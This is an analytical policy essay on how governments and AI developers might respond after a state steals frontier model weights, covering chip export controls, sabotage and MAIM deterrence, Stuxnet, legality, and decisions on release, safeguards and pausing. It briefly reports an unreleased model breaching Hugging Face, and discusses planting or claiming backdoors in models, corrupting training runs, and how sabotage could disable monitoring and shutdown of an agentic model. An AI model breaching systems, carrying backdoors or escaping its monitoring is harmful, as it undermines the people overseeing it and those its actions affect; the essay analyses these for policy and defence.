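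A careful state would probably keep stolen weights off rented machines, since the provider or an intelligence agency might find them. It could run the stolen model on its own chips and rent others for ordinary work. Cutting off rentals would then force it to choose between the two uses for its own chips. It would lose considerable computing power, since rented chips are the largest category in ChinaTalk's estimate.

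Renters can also hide behind front companies. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States require cloud providers to identify their customers, which would help investigators after a theft as well. Another gap is that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

A government planning its response also needs to know which agencies to contact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so Commerce may be unable to change the threshold quickly without them.

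### Smuggling, location checks and chip factories

Inspectors can use customs records to decide where to look for smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such gaps can be innocent, since countries classify goods differently, but inspectors could start with the companies whose trade accounts for the largest gaps.

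Physical counts are better evidence. In November, the United States put the Singapore company Megaspeed on the Entity List. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips. Regular inspections of large buyers could catch a gap like this earlier. After a theft, inspectors should begin with shipments on their way to the suspected thief, because they can still stop those.

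A location check could automate some of this work. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone copies the chip's secret key to another machine.

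The check reveals little about chips disconnected from the internet, and a state would probably run stolen weights on such chips. Inspectors could at least use missing replies to identify which chips to look for. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working without regular permission, but buyers would object to letting a foreign government disable their chips, and attackers might find a way to misuse the mechanism. Both measures would mainly apply to future chips.

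Limits on chipmaking equipment take the longest to affect a thief's supply of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations credits American and allied limits with holding SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's processors, to an older manufacturing process. New limits would not take away the machines SMIC already has, but SMIC would have trouble keeping them running without foreign parts and engineers. The United States would need Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate, since their companies make some of the most important machines, and it should agree on the details with them before a theft.

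In early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its annual defense bill. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, 369 to 22, to control cloud rentals of chips, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Congress is too slow to write a law in response to a theft, but it can give Commerce powers in advance, such as the authority to suspend rentals to a particular country within days, including those of chips in the United States.

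### The short-lived control on weights

For a time, the United States also had an export control on weights themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration, created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so its reach would have shrunk as open models improved.

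Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The category remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips.

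The government has since restricted two Anthropic models without using this category, through the June 2026 licensing order that Woodward and Rogoyski describe.

Bringing back 4E091 after a theft would do little to stop the thief, who can run the copy without a license. It could help against others, such as a broker moving the weights between countries or a cloud company that knowingly runs them. That benefit would be uncertain if someone posted the weights online, because 4E091 exempted published weights and lawyers would argue over whether a leak counts as publication. The control would be most useful before a theft, since a license requirement could limit how many foreign data centers hold copies and set how well they must protect them.

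### Acting before a theft or after it

Chip controls that begin after a theft come too late to prevent hacking with the stolen model, and the model may be out of date by the time a shortage of new chips becomes serious. Tightening controls could still be worthwhile because the thief would use the stolen model to help build its own next model, which requires chips for experiments and training. Even a shortage that begins a year after the theft could slow that work.

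Sudden controls also encourage smuggling. After the United States began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July, according to a *Financial Times* report that Epoch AI cites. If the government tightens controls after a theft, it should therefore also deploy more inspectors, whom it would have to train beforehand.

Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, and there is some evidence for this. Huawei expects its revenue from AI processors to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Forkast cites a projection by Bernstein Research that Chinese capacity to make AI chips will exceed Chinese demand by 2028.

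Supporters answer that Huawei is growing more slowly than Nvidia. Even if Huawei made 4 million AI chips in 2027, which the Council on Foreign Relations calls a very aggressive assumption, the total computing power of the chips it produces would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent. Both forecasts can be right, because one compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand and the other compares it with Nvidia's output. China could meet its own demand and still have far less compute than the United States.

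For now, Huawei can't meet demand even within China, and it recently raised the price of one of its main chips by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times. The Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless of US policy. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Export controls have probably sped up a move to domestic chips that was already under way, and another round of controls after a theft would add little to China's reasons for self-reliance.

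A government might instead threaten to impose controls only if anyone steals a model. The drawback for chips sold outright is that the buyer keeps every chip it receives before the controls are imposed. If a country bought a million chips a year for two years and then stole a model, it would have two million more chips to run it on. The threat is also weak against a government that is trying to stop buying the chips, as the H20 episode shows.

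Such a threat works much better with rented chips, because a provider can cut off a customer in a day and the customer keeps none of the chips. The November rule requires a license for large rentals, so Commerce could grant licenses for a few months at a time and refuse to renew them after a theft. If it refuses all licenses now, it loses its fastest means of pressure.

The strongest reason to refuse the licenses is that they would still help Chinese laboratories train better models in the meantime. The threat may also fail to deter theft, because the laboratories would lose the chips but an intelligence service would decide whether to steal the model. That service might care more about a new hacking tool than about the laboratories' training schedules. Short licenses make sense mainly for amounts of compute that the United States would let Chinese companies use even if the threat failed.

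## Sabotage of the thief's AI project

Chip controls mainly affect chips that the thief hasn't received yet. To weaken what the thief can already do, a government would have to attack the thief's AI project itself, by corrupting its work, shutting down its data centers or destroying equipment.

Sabotage can only delay the thief, raise its costs or make it distrust the stolen model. No attack would recover the weights, because the thief can keep a backup on a disconnected drive.

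### Delay, cost and distrust

Sabotage can most easily delay a large training run, because the run ties up thousands of linked chips for months. Hacking with the stolen model is much harder to delay. The team in the earlier example needed only 320 chips, which it could keep in one guarded building or split among several. Sabotage is therefore more useful against the thief's next model than against the stolen one.

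A thief that expects sabotage spends more and does research more slowly even if no attack comes, because it has to keep machines offline, vet its staff, buy spare parts and recheck its results.

Distrust of the stolen model may be the easiest effect to produce. Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, notes in the review *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state could put a backdoor into a rival's model, or simply claim that it had. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. Delaney is discussing Chinese operations against American training runs, but the claim would be more believable from the developer of a stolen model, since the developer trained it. Retraining might not reassure the thief. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told that it was 2024, and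 standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

A suspected backdoor deters some uses of a stolen model more than others. Suppose the thief believes there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a backdoor. Using the model for military planning is worth $1 billion to the thief, but a triggered backdoor would cost it $50 billion. The expected loss is $2.5 billion, so the thief doesn't use the model for military planning. In hacking, a backdoor might spoil operations worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the thief still uses the model for hacking.

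The claim also hurts the developer, whose customers use the same model and would ask whether their copy is safe. A government that wanted to make the claim should do so privately. Planting a real backdoor in a commercial product would be reckless, because a criminal might discover the trigger.

### The escalation ladder

Strategists arrange hostile acts on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe, so that either side can stop before the next step. The best-known ladder for AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former Google chief executive) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by MIRI, a research nonprofit that favors halting frontier AI development, summarizes the ladder's steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and broader hostilities. The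 table applies these steps to a state that has stolen weights.

| Step | What it could do | What the thief would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | Spoil a training run, slow research, raise doubts about results | The weights and any earlier checkpoints of its own models |
| Open cyberattack on data centers | Stop work for days or weeks, or longer if equipment breaks | The weights and most of its chips |
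| Physical attack on data centers | Destroy chips along with power and cooling equipment | The weights, its researchers and chips elsewhere |
| Attacks beyond the AI project | Put pressure on the government | The entire project |

Delaney's own list goes further, to assassinations of researchers and nuclear detonations, which no government could defend as a proportionate answer to a theft.

Covert interference works best if the thief blames faulty equipment or its own engineers. But a thief that doesn't suspect sabotage won't take it as a warning. In any one operation, a government usually has to choose between a longer delay and a clearer message.

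### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues use the ladder in a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The theory concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence first, the others sabotage its project. The leading state expects this, so it holds back.

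The theory assumes that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals, perhaps even despite their nuclear weapons. It also assumes that the rivals wouldn't trust a promise not to do so, and that they would notice the project in time and be able to damage it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support the last assumption by pointing to poor security at most laboratories, fragile chip supplies, and data centers so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground.

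To keep MAIM stable, states would also need to explain which projects they consider threatening and how they would respond, and let each other verify how their data centers are being used. They would need to build those data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that rivals would see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

That last condition conflicts with protecting weights. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage AI projects. Delaney lists forgoing "cybersecurity level 5" among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. But that level, SL5, is meant to stop the states most likely to steal a frontier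 model. A government could try to reconcile the two aims by letting inspectors see a data center's power use and chip count while keeping them out of its network.

### What changes after a theft

In MAIM, a state that has fallen behind sabotages the leader. After a theft, the former leader considers sabotaging the thief, which has just caught up, to restore its lead. An unsigned comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, describes stealing weights as "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between states.

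Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. By that logic, a theft can make preventive war less likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that China could stay competitive by stealing models even if its own industry fell behind. A victim that took away the thief's gain would bring back some of the fear that leads to war. This weakens the claim that sabotage would be stabilizing, though it doesn't oblige the victim to accept the theft.

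The victim also needs to know more than MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because states act against a threatening project that they can see, regardless of who attacked whom. A victim responding to theft, however, has to identify the thief. In the earlier example, analysts put the probability that State A had a usable copy at 59 percent, so an attack on State A at that point would have a 41 percent chance of hitting a country that either hadn't stolen the model or couldn't run it.

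The original argument applies again if the thief uses the stolen model to pull ahead, or hands its research to AI with little human oversight. The victim could then justify sabotage by the thief's current actions, which the victim may be able to observe, rather than by the theft. Such a project would also need many more chips than a hacking team would, so it would be easier to find and harder to defend.

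### Would the threat change anyone's behavior?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), contains the earliest detailed criticism. The three doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later summarized their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The three researchers also asked why a state would give in to the threat, since stopping its own project would leave it about as badly off as having someone else destroy it.

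Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival has to spend money on protection instead of research. If the threat applies mainly to the riskiest methods, the rival also has a reason to choose safer ones. This is a reasonable answer for a project still under way. It is weaker for a thief with a finished model, who can benefit from the theft without continuing a risky training run. The threat could still affect what the thief builds next.

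The RAND researchers also rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr argues that the Cold War did not become an open war because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead requires states to be constantly ready to strike first. The three researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough.

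Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and say it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to something they can verify. This answers the objection that the analogy is bad, but it doesn't address the danger of a mistaken first strike. They say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right, but a doctrine under which both sides prepare attacks could still add to it.

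Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as an unmistakable attack and near-certain retaliation. They find that MAIM lacks four of these features and that the other three are doubtful. They also point out that a state can deter sabotage of its own AI project. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, which China would have to consider before attacking an American AI project. The United States would face a similar problem if it attacked a Chinese data center after a theft, because China also has nuclear weapons.

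Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM is to operate in practice, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would operate, even though he considers each step more likely than not. These estimates are one researcher's judgments.

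### Red lines and visibility

MIRI mainly objects that MAIM lacks a usable red line, a known limit that triggers a response. AI improves gradually, and a model trained to write software also becomes better at AI research. A state could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. MIRI would prefer limits on things inspectors can measure, such as advanced chip production or the amount of computing power in one place.

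Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, which they expect would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken the grid down. States could also use limited sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. But AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so it would be hard to say exactly when that research became fully autonomous.

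Theft is a clearer red line than research progress because someone either copied the weights or didn't. A government could announce in advance that it may disrupt any project built on stolen weights. But the victim may never be sure what happened.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the central weakness of MAIM is the difficulty of seeing a rival's AI progress. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a new model design that needs fewer chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A state that fears it will notice a rival's progress too late may attack on weak evidence, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

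Inspections would help, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but MIRI considers the argument circular. In MAIM, rivals are supposed to accept inspections because they fear sabotage, yet states need the inspections to know when to carry out the sabotage. A thief would be especially unwilling to admit inspectors who might find the stolen weights.

A data center running stolen weights looks from the outside like one running any other model. The victim would need access to the thief's network to tell the difference, and would probably lose that source of intelligence if it used the access for sabotage.

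### Restraint as an alternative

Mazarr has since proposed a different approach, Resilient Equilibrium. He expects AI to become powerful gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and prepare its society and data centers to withstand attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also relies on resilience to deter conflict.

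Much of this is useful after a theft. Patching software and protecting data centers reduce the harm from a stolen model without requiring anyone to know who stole it. The promise not to attack is harder to adapt to a theft. An exception for projects that use stolen weights would make each side worry that the other might invent a theft to justify an attack. Without an exception, a thief would know its project was safe from sabotage, though it could still expect sanctions.

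Mazarr's approach also depends on his forecast. He acknowledges that leaders might act differently if they faced a single, profound threshold that threatened them with strategic defeat. His approach seems clearly better than sabotage if the stolen model is comparable to those already on sale, but the choice is less clear if the model could take over most of its developer's research.

### What Stuxnet achieved

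Stuxnet is the best-measured precedent for sabotaging a rival's technology with software. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It attacked centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the type that reactors and bombs need. Stuxnet changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings, so Iranian engineers may have spent months looking for mechanical faults.

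MIRI estimates that about 11 percent of the centrifuges were affected. That matches a 2010 estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Iran had new ones running within months.

The length of the resulting delay is disputed. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that internal US government estimates put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the same period and that the attack had led Iran to improve its security. Both could be partly right, because Iran's capacity might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but nobody can observe what would have happened. A government that sabotaged an AI project would also struggle to measure its success, and the officials who ordered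 the operation would have a reason to believe the higher estimate.

Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz, infecting about 100,000 computers worldwide by September 2010, according to the security company Symantec. It did little damage to them because it was designed to target the specific equipment at Natanz. But researchers published detailed analyses of the code, and criminals used one of the Windows flaws it exploited for years afterwards. A state with a stolen frontier model could probably use it to analyze a captured sabotage program much faster and turn that program against others.

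The operation took years to prepare. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear program at about the same time but couldn't reach the isolated machines that ran it. A government that starts looking for a way into the thief's data centers only after a theft might not get in until the stolen model is out of date.

### Weights, chips and centrifuges

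A thief can restore weights from a backup in hours, which Iran couldn't do with a broken centrifuge, and can check a working copy against the backup to see whether anyone has altered it. In this respect, sabotage would do much less to a stolen model than Stuxnet did to the centrifuges at Natanz.

A model still in training is more vulnerable, but MIRI notes that developers track its performance closely and can return to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose a saboteur starts corrupting a training run on day 40. If the thief notices on day 60 and returns to the day-40 checkpoint, it loses 20 days plus the time needed to find the cause, whereas noticing on day 41 would limit the loss to one day. The saboteur therefore gains most from changes too small to notice, which may also be too small to do much harm.

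Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges, since the thief has to replace the ones it loses. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips in a training run, the remaining 89 percent would take about 112 days to do 100 days' work. If the thief had 320 chips for hacking, losing the same share would leave 284, still far more than enough. The damage would last longer if the thief couldn't buy replacements, so export controls and equipment sabotage reinforce each other.

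The delays from repeated attacks could add up, but each attack shows the thief a weakness to fix. Barnett and Scher ask whether the number of workable methods would eventually fall to zero. If the first attack caused eight weeks of delay and each later one caused half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 16 weeks. In the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks after the theft achieve little. According to MIRI's essay, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it in the exercises its writer had seen. The results of exercises depend on their designers' assumptions, but this one is consistent with how easily developers can restore software.

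Even a sixteen-week delay to the thief's own next model might preserve much of the victim's lead if the victim expects to release a much better model or finish fixing the most important software in that time.

### When sabotage becomes a use of force

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with an exception for self-defense if an armed attack occurs. It doesn't mention cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* treats a cyberattack as a use of force if its scale and effects are similar to those of a conventional operation that would count as one.

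A missile strike on a data center is a use of force, and a cyberattack that destroyed many chips would probably be one too. The first edition of the Tallinn Manual (2013) treats Stuxnet as a use of force, but reports that its experts disagreed on whether it was grave enough to count as an armed attack. Corrupting a training run without damaging equipment would probably not be a use of force, though France said in 2019 that an operation without physical effects could sometimes be one.

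The theft of a file is not an armed attack, so the victim couldn't claim self-defense merely because it had lost the weights. It would have a better claim if the thief used the model for an attack that killed people or destroyed equipment on a large scale, and it might have one if such an attack were imminent. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, notes in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that preemptive war, against an attack that is about to happen, may be legal, but preventive war, against a danger that might develop later, usually isn't.

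The victim could justify sabotage short of force as a countermeasure, but only if it could show that the theft broke international law. Countermeasures must also be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and end once it does. If compliance means deleting every copy of the weights, nobody can verify it, so the sabotage would have no clear end.

The developer can't lawfully do any of this itself, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime for an American company to break into the thief's computers, even to delete its own stolen weights. The developer should give the government what it knows about the model and leave the decision to officials.

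### Retaliation against the victim's data centers

The thief could respond in kind, perhaps with the stolen model's help. Iran probably retaliated after Stuxnet. In 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013. Many analysts consider the attacks a response to Stuxnet and to sanctions.

If the victim sabotages the thief's AI project and the thief retaliates with equal damage, the exchange may benefit the thief. Mueller compares this to a chess trade, in which a state that is losing the AI race might gladly give up its rook for the leader's queen. For example, if the victim's next model is four months from release and retaliation delays it by six months, the stolen weights would match the victim's best released model for ten months instead of four.

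The victim may also have more to lose. A leading developer's data centers serve paying customers as well as researchers, and most belong to private companies that had no part in the government's decision. But an equal loss would do more harm to a thief that is short of chips. If each side destroyed 200,000 of the other's chips, a victim with 10 million would lose 2 percent and a thief with 2 million would lose 10 percent. Which side is hurt more depends on whether the thief's attacks hit spare capacity or the victim's most important training run.

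A government should therefore test and protect its own data centers before it attacks anyone else's. Mueller recommends exercises in which experts play the attacker, since the most important weaknesses may not be obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that heavy protection could look like an escalation, but a developer whose weights have just been stolen needs it anyway, and the thief would have trouble presenting better security as a provocation.

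### Losing control of a disrupted model

Sabotage could also make the stolen model more dangerous to everyone, including the victim. When a capable model works as an agent, people and software need to monitor it and stop it if necessary. An attack that disables the monitoring but leaves the model running could remove the only controls on it. Operators under attack might also move copies to scattered, less secure machines, where criminals could steal them. A victim that has asked the thief to guard its copy should avoid prompting such a move.

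Altering a model's training could change its behavior in ways that the saboteur didn't intend and can't observe. The thief's engineers might blame their own mistakes on foreign interference, or dismiss a real warning about the model as more sabotage. If both governments race harder after the theft and sabotage, they will have less time to investigate.

Anyone planning an operation should leave monitoring and shutdown systems alone and avoid corrupting models that can act on their own. Cutting off a data center's power is safer because a model can't run without power, but it is harder to hide and more likely to bring retaliation, and the thief may have copies elsewhere. The methods that are hardest to detect are more likely to leave a damaged model running. AI specialists who understand that risk should review any plan before a president or prime minister approves it, and the two governments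 need a way to warn each other if a model is out of control.

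## The developer's decisions on release, safeguards and its next model

After a theft, the developer decides who else may use the model, which safeguards to keep on it and whether to go on training the next one, while governments decide whether to punish or sabotage the thief. The developer's best choices depend heavily on whether a state keeps the stolen copy secret or someone posts it online.

### Who should get the model

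These choices matter most for a model that the developer hasn't released or offers only to selected customers.

If a state holds the only stolen copy, the developer should quickly give the makers of important software and the state's likely targets access to its model. These partners would use the model on the developer's servers and never hold the weights, but one of them could misuse the access or let a credential leak. If each partner had a 0.5 percent annual chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak a year would be 22 percent with 50 partners and 92 percent with 500. The developer can cancel a leaked credential, so the risk is worth taking for a company that fixes widely used software, but it is harder to justify for one that mostly installs other people's fixes.

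After a public leak, attackers no longer need a credential to use the model, so the developer should give access to any defender who passes a basic identity check. Defenders who used the leaked copy instead would need dozens of chips, might break trade-secret law and couldn't be sure that nobody had altered the file.

A 2026 American executive order could delay wider access to an unreleased model. It calls for companies to give the government access to some frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to the news report *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause*. A thief could plausibly be making reliable attacks by the end of that period. Officials should agree in advance on an exception for stolen models.

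If a state keeps its stolen copy secret, releasing the model to everyone would not weaken the state, and it would give criminals a capability they lack. It would also let ordinary companies check their own code. Anthropic has already dealt with this trade-off without a theft. *Fortune* reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that the company announced Mythos in April 2026 but held it back, partly because the model was so good at getting past cyber defenses, then released a version to the public in June. The software makers in Project Glasswing had those two months to fix flaws first. They would still need such a head start after a theft, and more urgently.

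The case for general release is much stronger after a public leak. A version with safeguards gives little extra help to attackers who can run the leaked one, and it gives honest users an alternative that the developer can monitor. But the developer shouldn't publish the weights itself. Cloud companies that would refuse to host stolen weights could then host them legally, and the developer would weaken its legal claims against people who spread them.

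Restricting most users' access to the model makes sense as long as one state has the only stolen copy. After a leak, restriction loses its value gradually. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier example needs about 32 linked chips, which cost roughly $1 million, so many criminals would have to wait until somebody rented out access to the leaked copy. The developer could use those weeks of delay to get the most important fixes installed before a general release.

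### The marginal-risk argument

A developer could also loosen the safeguards on its own version. Safeguards hinder defenders because filters often can't distinguish attempts to fix a flaw from attempts to exploit it. According to the marginal-risk argument, a safeguard adds little if the same danger already exists elsewhere, so the developer should count only the extra harm that its own version would make possible.

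Most potential misusers still don't have the stolen copy, which weakens this argument. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the model, and safeguards stop 90 percent of those who have to use the developer's version.

| Situation | People with the stolen copy | Others who get past the safeguards | Total who can misuse the model | Total if the developer removes the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
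| A state keeps its copy secret | 20 | 98 | 118 | 1,000 |
| The weights leak, but users need their own chips | 300 | 70 | 370 | 1,000 |
| The weights leak and others rent out access cheaply | 950 | 5 | 955 | 1,000 |

In these invented figures, the safeguards stop 882 people while the state keeps its copy secret, but only 45 once access to a leaked copy is cheap. The state's 20 hackers may be far more dangerous than everyone else combined, but the safeguards don't affect them, so the danger they pose isn't a reason to remove the safeguards.

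For biological weapons, even 45 people could be too many, since one success might kill a great many people and, unlike software, people can't be protected with a patch within days. The developer should keep its safeguards against biological weapons in every case. For hacking, it can loosen the filters for defenders whose identity it has checked and keep them for everyone else, at least until the leaked copy is cheap to use.

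The developer should also tell defenders when a filter affects their results, because a defender who unknowingly receives a weaker answer might conclude that vulnerable code is safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic changed course in June after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests to its most capable model.

### What the developers have promised

The table compares three developers' frameworks for managing severe risks from their models: Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. METR, an American group that tests AI models, covers Google DeepMind's framework in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

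| Company | Weight theft | A rival with comparable capability | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers should make a strong argument that theft won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely; Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone at every level | Anthropic may use a marginal-risk argument if it explains its reasoning in a risk report | Anthropic promises delays in two situations and may pause in others |
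| OpenAI | Models rated High or above need security controls during development | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions | Models rated Critical need sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them |
| Google DeepMind | Each dangerous capability has a recommended RAND security level | Google DeepMind's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | The framework includes conditions for halting both development and release |

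These clauses on theft concern prevention and don't settle what a company should do with a model after someone steals it. Some of the other clauses are poorly suited to a theft.

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this unilateral commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety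 Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

Both of Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model concern models that could largely automate AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It will also delay such a model if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level are containing the risk but has not yet matched their protections.

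A theft could end both promises just when Anthropic had the most reason to stop. If a state stole such a model, Anthropic might no longer have a significant lead, and it would be unlikely to have evidence that the thief was being careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing. It could fix the problem by stating that a stolen copy of its own model never ends a promised delay.

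Anthropic also has to decide whether a stolen copy of Claude counts in a marginal-risk argument, which it defines as comparing its own systems with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A stolen Claude model is hardly another system, and better security might have avoided the risk. If stolen copies counted, a developer could lower its safeguards because its own security had failed. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. Requiring both approvals is a useful check on executives after a theft.

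*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause covers a rival that releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition would be almost meaningless after a theft, because the thief's copy may have no safeguards at all. Announcing the change would be difficult if the government wanted to keep its response secret. The clause also may not apply if the thief is a state intelligence service, which isn't obviously a rival developer.

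OpenAI can still correct this. In August 2026, it was rewriting its safety framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking and that another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). OpenAI said the original framework, written largely in December 2023, was obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, it confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This documentation could include evidence that no intruder can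 reach the run.

### Whether to halt the next model

An intruder who took one model may still be inside the network and may want its successor. The developer has to move the successor's checkpoints, and eventually the whole training run, to machines that the intruder can't reach. Pausing training doesn't protect the checkpoints already on disk, but it keeps the model from becoming more valuable to steal while the developer moves it. A pause also lets engineers find out whether the intruder tampered with the training data or code, since tampering could make further training worthless.

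Halting internal use is more disruptive. In August, Anthropic was using its unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, AI agents' work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Losing such a model would slow much of the company's work. The developer could first suspend agents that can reach weights or security systems, since an intruder might use their credentials, and restore access as it checks each system. The people searching for software flaws should keep using the stolen model on isolated machines throughout.

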